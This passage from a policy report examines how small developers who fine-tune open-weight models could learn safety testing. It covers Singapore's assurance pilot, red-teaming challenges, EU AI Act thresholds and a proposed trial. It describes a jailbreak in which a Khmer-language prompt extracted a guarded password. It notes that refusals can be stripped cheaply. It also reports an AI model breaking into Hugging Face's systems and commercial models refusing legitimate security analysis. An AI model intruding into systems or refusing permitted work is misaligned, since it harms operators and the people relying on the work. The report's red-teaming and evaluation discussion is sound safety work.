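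ST Engineering, a Singaporean defence and technology group, had more practice. It spent 18 days on the project and AIDX spent 29, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*. The product analyses news and other media for misinformation, so the company took about a week to define what counts as biased or alarmist analysis, and another week to choose guardrails and build them into the product. It is hard to learn how to make these decisions from a document, and ST Engineering made them with an experienced tester involved.

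Changi Airport's chatbot had the most useful test plan. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes a baseline test, a round of improvements and a follow-up test to check whether the improvements had worked. One of the two testers, PRISM Eval, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts. The other, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its AI graders matched the agreed criteria. The airport's team and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on their part, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the systems.

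Two of these four case studies, on Changi Airport and ST Engineering, describe changes to a product or its safeguards. None of the four gives undisguised scores or records whether the organisation has since tested a new version without outside help. A record of such a test would be the best evidence that know-how had passed from the tester to the deployer.

The scheme can also reach small organisations. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) covers a volunteer-run fact-checking service, whose tester found that ready-made benchmarks were a poor guide to overall robustness. If somebody showed it an example, the firm in Mombasa could learn this without paying for a full test.

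### Singapore's scheme against the criteria

By May 2026 the scheme had tested 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 from the pilot and 13 newer ones. Fourtitude, Changi General Hospital and the technology company NCS appear in both groups, each with a different tester the second time.

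Their return is the only sign of lasting use in the published record. The organisations evidently thought outside testing was worth repeating, and the hospital and NCS brought new products. But the organisations may have returned because they still could not do the work themselves. The other 14 may have stopped testing, or learned enough to continue alone. Fourtitude, at least, seems to have gained some judgement. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections Insights and Readiness for 2026* reports that Fourtitude's second project led to the conclusion that developers cannot "copy-paste" guardrails and must tailor them to the context.

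Cost is a bigger problem for small firms. The organisers charge nothing for introductions and advice, but testers may charge for their work. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the organisers were working towards paying part of these fees, with preference likely for tests carried out in Singapore. AIDX's 29 days for ST Engineering would cost $29,000 at an assumed rate of $1,000 a day, about 24 times the $1,200 assumed earlier for the Mombasa firm's own six-day check. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained of the cost and complexity of testing, particularly for organisations without specialist staff or large security budgets.

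The admission rules might also exclude ordinary products, because an application must add something new to the organisers' body of knowledge, such as an industry or type of risk that the pilot did not cover. This is sensible for a scheme meant to produce standards, but spreading a practice means repeating it with many similar firms. A customer-service chatbot needs testing just as much when many others like it have already been tested.

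The scheme's records are better than most. They name nearly all the participants and often give the hours worked, so an outsider could check the details with the firms. But the test results remain confidential, and AIDX planned to delete its data on Fourtitude's chatbot when the project ended, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. There is also no comparison group to show what the deployers would have done without the scheme.

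The pilot did well against its organisers' aims, which were to collect good practice, develop a market for outside testing and improve testing tools. They did not set out to teach deployers to do the testing themselves. IMDA has produced a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks and discusses how to decide whether a score is good enough. In May 2026 it also announced a programme to accredit testers, which could help small firms that lack the knowledge to judge testers themselves.

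The guide has changed practice in at least one firm, though the evidence is a success story selected by its publisher, IMDA. IMDA reports that CREX, whose platform reports companies' carbon emissions, used the guide to formalise its testing. The team also tied the model's answers to a checked database and had people review its output.

The current scheme also leaves out the upstream developer. When Singapore set up a forerunner in 2023, it recognised that companies that train models had most of the skill in evaluation, so each project was supposed to include an upstream developer, a downstream developer and an outside tester, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launch first-of-its-kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox*. The later pilot paired only deployers and testers. This made projects easier to arrange, but a specialist tester usually cannot explain how Alibaba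 taught Qwen to refuse a request.

### Joint exercises and outside red teams

Government institutes have been learning from one another by testing models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published the guide to automated evaluation described earlier, was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led its pilot exercise, which tested a single model. A later exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's open-weight Gemma 2 in several languages. People who knew the languages caught errors in the automated grading, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit*.

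This is supervised practice for government evaluators, so a downstream developer benefits only if the institutes pass on what they learn. The guide they published in July 2026 is one way to do that. Kenya is among the countries behind the guide, so officials in Nairobi may be able to advise the firm in Mombasa, but helping small companies would have to become part of their job.

Singapore's red-teaming challenges train a different group. The first brought together 54 experts from nine countries, in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, and more than 300 people took part online, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. The experts looked for stereotypes in four language models, some of them open, and more than 1,000 prompts succeeded (IMDA, 2025). In 2026, over 80 people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data (IMDA, *Singapore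 AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

One exercise from the 2026 challenge shows what local testers can add. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes an application meant to keep a password secret. It refused an English request for hints, but revealed the password when someone wrote in Khmer that they were learning the language and asked for the word that solved the level. The two prompts also differed in wording, so language may not fully explain the different results. Even so, a developer without Khmer speakers would be unlikely to try the Khmer prompt.

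The participants attacked other people's products, so the challenges did not directly teach developers to repair their own. They did give experts outside computer science some experience of red-teaming. None of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with such experts to test a language model. An organiser could easily introduce the best participants to small firms in their own countries.

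In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced that Microsoft would work with universities, researchers and regional experts through its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) to find risks in frontier AI systems. Know-how about local languages and harms passes mainly from these partners to Microsoft.

Some of this expertise could benefit local developers. A Swahili-speaking doctor who spent a month looking for faults in a large model would learn which kinds of question tend to make it fail, and could then help a clinic. That depends on whether the agreement lets the doctor reuse the prompts and methods elsewhere, and whether the large company hires the doctor permanently. EXTRA could therefore strengthen local developers or take away the few people able to help them. A useful measure would be how many partners later test a product made in their own region.

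### Courses, workshops and plans

The most technical of the recent courses comes from SpecterOps, an American security company, in partnership with OpenAI. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes eight hours of material, with practical exercises, on threat models, attacks on language models and defensive security work. Participants get 30 days' access to the material and a separate 30 days' access to OpenAI's coding agent.

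The exercises are a strength, because studies of workplace safety courses found that people learn more from practice than from lectures. But the course is for security practitioners, and its topics are closer to protecting a company's systems than to checking whether a fine-tuned model still refuses a request for a forged prescription. A graduate might be able to red-team the help line in a day, but would probably need further training to write paired prompts or check a grader.

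Many other programmes teach people to use or govern AI. In September 2026 the African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), Google and the training company Apolitical launched free online courses for African officials. Topics include the basics of AI, leadership and procurement, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). These subjects are useful to an official buying a health chatbot, for example, but officials who finish the courses should not be counted as able to evaluate a model's safety.

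Workshops are harder to classify because a few days can include anything from speeches to supervised testing. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research and Malaysia's cyber security agency held one on AI and cybersecurity in Putrajaya from 24 to 26 November 2026 (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR and Malaysia join forces on AI and cybersecurity*). The following week, UNDP brought young innovators from South Africa, Rwanda, Malawi, Zambia and Togo to Johannesburg for five days on building AI products (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP Brings Young AI Innovators From Five Countries to Johannesburg*).

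The Johannesburg participants resemble the firm in Mombasa much more than most people on AI courses do. Five days would be enough for each team to write 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, run them on its own model and read the answers. Including this exercise in a workshop would meet the criterion of supervised practice at little extra cost, and the participants could keep comparing notes afterwards.

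Fellowships last longer, so they are better suited to skills that people learn by working with someone experienced. Their usefulness depends heavily on the subject and the host. The disarmament institute runs a fellowship for women in AI alongside its training in disarmament and international law, but a downstream developer would gain more from a few months with a team that evaluates models. A fellowship usually trains one person, and a firm that sends its only tester abroad might lose that person to the host. Sending two people for a shorter time, or bringing the expert to the firm, would be safer.

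Governments also have larger plans. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on cooperation in building AI capacity, and that September China announced an action plan that included training for developing countries. Both aim mainly to widen access to AI and its benefits. Such plans could also fund training in safety engineering, but that training is hard to assess until someone decides who will attend and what they will practise.

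The table compares the eight programmes.

| Programme | Participants | Length | What they work on | Evidence of changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Assurance Pilot and Sandbox | Deployers and specialist testers | Often 2–4 weeks in the pilot, up to 3 months now | The deployer's own product, which the specialist tests | Product changes in some cases, three returning deployers |
| Singapore's red-teaming challenges | Regional experts and online volunteers | Short events | Other people's models and applications | Not the main aim, which was to find faults |
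| International network's joint exercises | Government institutes | A series since 2024 | Published models | Lessons about the institutes' own methods |
| EXTRA | Universities, researchers and regional experts | Began July 2026 | Frontier AI systems | Too early |
| SpecterOps and OpenAI course | Security practitioners | 8 hours | Practical exercises | Too early |
| African Development Bank courses | African officials | Self-paced | Using, managing and buying AI | Too early |
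| Putrajaya workshop | Convened by a UN institute and a Malaysian agency | 3 days | AI and cybersecurity | Too early |
| Johannesburg workshop | Young AI innovators | 5 days | Building AI products | Too early |

Of the eight programmes, only Singapore's assurance scheme has published accounts of downstream organisations changing their products after taking part. These accounts come from participants and organisers, with no comparison group. Five of the other programmes began in or after July 2026, so it is too early to expect evidence of lasting change from them. The remaining two are old enough to judge but have published no such accounts.

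### The organisers' defence

Organisers can reasonably reply that waiting for proof would have been worse. Singapore's pilot began in February 2025 and had matched 33 organisations by May. Recruitment for a randomised trial would probably have taken all of those months. Fine-tuning methods and base models also change quickly, so a course might be out of date by the end of a three-year trial.

Networks are valuable too, because a firm that meets a tester at a workshop has someone to ask when a result looks odd. The firm in Mombasa has no such contact. More than 80 practitioners attended the session on Singapore's latest case studies. One useful conversation there might do more good than a long manual, though it is impossible to know how many took place.

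Confidentiality probably also helped. Banks would be reluctant to join if they had to publish every failure, and the testers did not want to reveal all their methods. There was also no agreed standard to measure against. The Changi Airport case study says there is no accepted threshold for how robust a public chatbot should be.

These are good reasons for a light evaluation in the first year, but they are less convincing now that the scheme is nearly two years old. To find out whether firms still test, the organisers could ask each of the pilot's 17 deployers whether it has tested its latest version, who did the work and whether it kept the files. They would not need to publish scores or agree on a safe threshold. Asking these questions would take a few days, and even a poor result would help the organisers design the next round.

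### A trial for small teams

A follow-up survey would show what participants do, but not what they would have done without help. A randomised trial could estimate that, and it would not need to be very large if the programme worked about as well as the consulting in India's textile mills.

The trial would recruit teams of two to twenty people who had already fine-tuned an open-weight chat model for a product and expected to release another version within nine months. Every team would receive the same written guide, links to free tools and $1,200 for six days of safety work on its current model. Half the teams, chosen at random, would also join groups of four teams. An experienced evaluator would coach each group for three months while its members tested their own models.

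Paying both groups distinguishes a lack of know-how from a lack of time. If the uncoached teams test as well as the coached ones, funders can save the cost of coaching. Coaching should follow the order of the work, starting with the risks and the paired prompts. Teams would then compare their model with the upstream developer's, check the grader and repair the faults. The coach would explain and review, but the teams would run the tests themselves.

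The main outcome would come from the next release, six to nine months after the coaching ended, with no payment for the testing. Researchers would ask for the team's files and count the test as adequate if it met four conditions:

- It used at least 100 harmful prompts and 100 similar but harmless ones, chosen for the product.
- The team ran them on both the upstream developer's chat model and its own.
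- A person read all the answers or checked at least 50 of the grader's verdicts.
- The team kept the answers and recorded the settings.

Assessors would not know which teams had received coaching. All teams would agree at the start to share their files for the same small fee, whatever the files contained. A team that released a new version but had no test files would count as not having tested.

In India, plants with months of help adopted about 26 percentage points more of the recommended practices than plants that received only a diagnosis. Suppose, then, that 20 per cent of the uncoached teams and 45 per cent of the coached ones run an adequate test. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the number needed in each half is:

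n = 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.25² ≈ 52

Two adjustments raise the number of teams the trial needs. Teams coached together tend to do similarly well, which multiplies the number by 1.3 if groups have four teams and the correlation between their results is a modest 0.1. If a fifth of the teams close or never release another version, the trial must also start with a quarter more teams. The table applies both adjustments to three possible effect sizes.

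| Share of teams that test adequately, uncoached and coached | Teams per half before adjustment | Teams per half after adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 45% | 52 | 84 | 168 |
| 20% and 35% | 136 | 220 | 440 |
| 20% and 30% | 291 | 472 | 944 |

A trial with 168 teams seems feasible, but the Indian result may be too optimistic a basis for it, because the mills had more intensive help and the practices made them money. If the true effect were 10 points, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect it. A trial that split Singapore's 30 applications into two groups of 15 teams could reliably detect only a rise from 20 to about 65 per cent, even without the adjustments.

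Researchers should also test the finished models, because a team could satisfy the four conditions and still release an unsafe product. An independent laboratory could run prompts the teams had not seen, in each team's language, and report how often the models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. In Han and Takahashi's audit, the changes in safety among the eleven small derivatives had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the teams' models varied as much, the smallest version of the trial could detect an average difference of about 5 points. It could therefore find a substantial benefit, but could not measure how many patients the coaching had protected.

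Payments to 168 teams would total about $202,000. If each of the 21 coached groups needed ten days of an expert's time at $800 a day, coaching would add $168,000. Checking the files, preparing the hidden prompts and running the trial might bring the total to between $500,000 and $600,000. If a fifth of the 84 coached teams dropped out, about 67 would reach the next release. At the hoped-for effect, coaching would lead about 17 extra teams to test adequately, at a coaching cost of $10,000 each. If the effect were only 10 points, that cost would rise to about $25,000, and writing better tools or shared prompts would probably be a better use of the money.

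Recruitment would be the hardest part. When Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users for interviews, only 13 took part. At that rate, finding 168 teams would require about 8,600 invitations, but the payment and free coaching should attract more interest. Regional institutes, universities and Singapore's testing companies could help find teams and supply coaches. The volunteers would probably care more about safety than the average developer, so the results would apply best to people who want to do safety work but lack the means.

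A second check a year after the first would show whether teams keep up the practice after changing base models or losing an engineer. The uncoached teams should receive coaching only after that check. If the laboratory found a dangerous fault in any team's model during the trial, it should tell the team at once, even though this might slightly weaken the comparison.

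## Laws, platforms and customers as reasons to learn

Teams that volunteer for coaching already want to test their models. Many others could learn how but still wouldn't test, because most of the benefit goes to someone else. In the earlier example, a $1,200 safety check prevented $6,000 of harm, of which the firm in Mombasa would have borne only $300.

Customers could correct this by paying more for a tested product, if they could recognise one. Suppose two firms offer the clinic the same help line, and one charges $1,200 more because it has tested for wrong doses. Both say their product is safe, and both do well in a demonstration. The clinic can't see what the extra money buys, but it notices at once that the tested product is released several days later. It will probably choose the cheaper one, and the careful firm then has less reason to test next time.

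### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ calculations to train.

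Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, a downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the developer cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is one of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

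For many language models, the Commission estimates training computation as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Suppose the eight-billion-parameter model that the firm in Mombasa chose had trained on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose also that the nurses' 3,000 exchanges average 500 tokens each and that the firm runs through them three times, which makes 4.5 million tokens. Then:

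- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³
- threshold: a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³
- fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷

The fine-tune uses about a millionth of the threshold amount of computation, and a LoRA adapter takes less computation than this formula assumes. The firm would need to train on more than three billion exchanges to exceed the threshold.

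The table compares these figures with the main legal thresholds. The SEA-LION estimate combines the 13,000 processor-hours calculated earlier with the chip speed and utilisation assumed in one of the Commission's examples.

| Training run or threshold | Calculations |
|---|---|
| The firm's fine-tune | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Retraining both SEA-LION v4.8 models | about 2.3 × 10²² |
| Fallback threshold for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² |
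| Threshold for modifying the firm's model | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California's frontier law | 10²⁶ |

Even a national project to retrain a model for a whole region could therefore fall below the threshold. The Commission intended this, and its *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold exempts most people who fine-tune a model and that those who cross it need to document only their own changes.

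The computation used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much its abilities have changed, but not to whether it still refuses harmful requests. Removing refusals takes very little computation, so a derivative can lose nearly all its safeguards and remain far below the threshold. Nearly all derivatives are below it, and the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that these smaller modifications comply.

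A small firm can also become a model provider without fine-tuning. If an upstream developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, and the firm builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. If the firm in Mombasa used such a model and sold its help line to a clinic in Lisbon, it could owe regulators documents about training data it has never seen.

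### What upstream developers must pass on

Providers of general-purpose models have to prepare two sets of documents. One, for companies that build on the model, covers its intended tasks, use policy, technical specifications, installation and data sources. The other describes the provider's tests of the model and their results, but the provider has to give it only to regulators who ask. The firm in Mombasa would learn more about safety testing from the regulators' set.

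Many open-weight developers need not prepare either, because the Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without charge, and must publish its weights, architecture and information about its use. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

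Most of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had permissive licences, so many of their developers could probably claim the exemption from documenting them for customers. The legal argument for the exemption is that open models support research and are already transparent. The research argument is persuasive, since a university might not release a model at all if it had to maintain two sets of documents. The transparency argument is weaker, because nobody can tell from a file of weights which requests the developer tested, or in which languages. Companies must document closed models for customers even though they can still repair them, but developers who give up that control by releasing the weights are often exempt.

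Even under the exemption, information about a model's use must cover its capabilities and limitations. The Commission could ask developers to include measured failure rates in that information.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Downstream companies can now also complain to the office about poor documentation, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But a complaint will achieve little if the upstream developer is exempt.

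The office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That may be enough to supervise the large upstream developers. But if each of the 36 examined one Qwen derivative every working day, checking the existing 170,000 would take about 19 years.

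### Duties that depend on the product

The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which apply however little computation a developer used. A help line that gives out opening hours would probably not be high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be. The provider of a high-risk system would need technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment that the product meets the rules. Anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes on these duties.

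Amendments in 2026 gave such developers a stronger claim to help. Under the current text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original system's provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, which is close to the handover that downstream developers need. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious companies will probably do so.

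The same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its components. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, a firm that built an emergency triage system on a downloaded Qwen model would need an agreement with Alibaba. Airbnb and DoorDash have no contract with a Chinese developer, so a five-person firm would find it hard to get one. The AI Office may publish standard terms, which would help. In June 2026 it was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

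None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the main start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. Most systems on the market by December 2027 will be exempt unless their makers substantially modify them later. A team therefore has some reason to release early and then change as little as possible. If the Commission counted safety fine-tuning as a substantial modification, the rule could discourage teams from fixing safety problems.

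Lawmakers also softened the part of the Act that came closest to a duty to learn. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that support such learning, because the stricter duty burdened small firms. Under the regulation, the Commission and national governments should also help by offering training.

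The same regulation created a new reason to learn safety fine-tuning. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. It has no computing threshold, so it can apply to a two-person company with an image app. The safeguards suggested in the regulation include refusal training, guardrails and filters. They have to work "demonstrably", which is hard to show without testing. But testing for abuse material is legally risky because the exception for red-teaming depends on national law.

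### China and the United States

Chinese scholars and officials are discussing a system that would regulate open-weight models according to how sensitive they are. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that law professor Chen Bing made in May at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic models with the authorities. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models relevant to national security would mostly stay closed. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public. As of August the proposal was not law, although the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

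Such a system would mainly determine which models foreign developers can download. It could lead Chinese companies to test more before release, but downstream developers would benefit only if the companies published the tests. If Beijing blocked the release of a model's successor, teams abroad might keep using the old version with its faults.

Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt free models will also naturally accept the technical and governance norms that come with them. This is plausible for file formats and software, but less so for safety testing while Qwen's model cards contain so little about it.

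American rules barely apply to downstream developers either. California's frontier law requires developers to disclose safety risks, but it mainly covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models as of July 2025, only voluntary guidelines from NIST. A small team can use those guidelines as a checklist, but nobody will verify that it did.

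The federal government also had no legal means of controlling published weights as of August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. An export rule from January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published ones, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. By July 2026 the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open models by country of origin. A ban on Chinese models would make many American companies change their base model. They would then need to repeat their safety tests, and a ban would not provide the training to do so.

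### What hubs and buyers ask for

A platform's rules could apply to developers in every country. Hugging Face's standard model card has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but they are optional. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer who uploads a model is its provider, so the platform does not take on that developer's duties.

Hugging Face could ask uploaders to report how often the parent model and the derivative comply with the same set of harmful prompts, and label the page "not tested" if they don't. Some uploaders would invent the numbers, so the platform would also need to ask for the models' answers and rerun a sample of the tests. It could limit the rule to the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads, so that students and hobbyists could still upload experiments freely.

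Customers have the most direct influence, because they can refuse to pay. Suppose the clinic asks every bidder for its test prompts and the model's answers from before and after fine-tuning. If the contract would earn the firm $10,000, the $1,200 check pays for itself once it raises the chance of winning by 12 percentage points. A nurse could read twenty of the answers in half an hour and see whether the prompts had anything to do with patients. A ministry that buys for many clinics could write the requirement once and use it in every contract.

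Some buyers do not want more refusals. Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. These refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. A good contract would therefore limit both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of legitimate ones.

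Insurance would do little to encourage safety testing unless the firm is liable for the harm, because an insurer gains from testing only if it would otherwise have to pay. In the Mombasa example, the firm bears at most $300 of the harm that testing prevents, so no sensible discount could cover a $1,200 check. If the law made the firm liable for half of the $6,000, an insurer covering that liability could take $1,500 off the premium for a tested product, leaving the firm $300 better off and the insurer $1,500 better off. Insurers would still struggle to set the discount, because serious harm is rare and they have few past claims to learn from.

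Certification has a different weakness, because a certificate for one version of a model provides little evidence about the next, and the firm may retrain its help-line model three times a year. A certificate for the team's testing process would stay useful longer, provided the certifier also looked at recent test files.

### Skill or paperwork

No published study seems to show that a law, a platform rule or a contract has led small teams to test their models more. The European powers are only four months old and mostly concern upstream developers. Gao reports that more than 180 organisations have signed an EU code on AI-generated content, but the code deals with labelling, and signing it does not show what a company does in practice.

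Researchers could use the new ban to test whether the law changes what developers report and the models they release. They could count the model pages that describe safety tests before and after December 2026, comparing image models, which the ban affects most, with text models, which it barely affects. A rise only among image models would suggest that the law had changed what developers report. Rerunning the tests would show whether it had changed the models.

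Supporters of regulation can argue, following Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning, that companies would invest more in learning about safety testing if a legal duty made that knowledge more valuable. A duty would also help an engineer who wants six days for testing to persuade whoever promised the delivery date. If it brought specialist testers more customers, they might charge small firms less.

Critics can point to the burden of compliance, and EU lawmakers partly agree. In the 2026 regulation, they acknowledged that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The 31 to 52 days of safety work estimated earlier for a first release would take 2.5 to 4 per cent of a five-person firm's annual working time, but only about 0.03 per cent at a firm of 500. Some small firms would give up the product, and patients might then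 turn to a general chatbot that nobody had tested on local questions.

The EU has tried to reduce this burden with simpler documentation and lower maximum fines for small companies, and in 2026 it extended such relief to many firms with up to 750 staff. Simpler forms are sensible because they save writing time without removing the need to test. Long forms can even hinder learning, because a firm that can satisfy a regulator with a description of its safety process can hire a consultant to write it, without its engineers learning anything. A set of 200 prompts, two sets of answers and a record of the settings is harder to fake, because an inspector might rerun the test.
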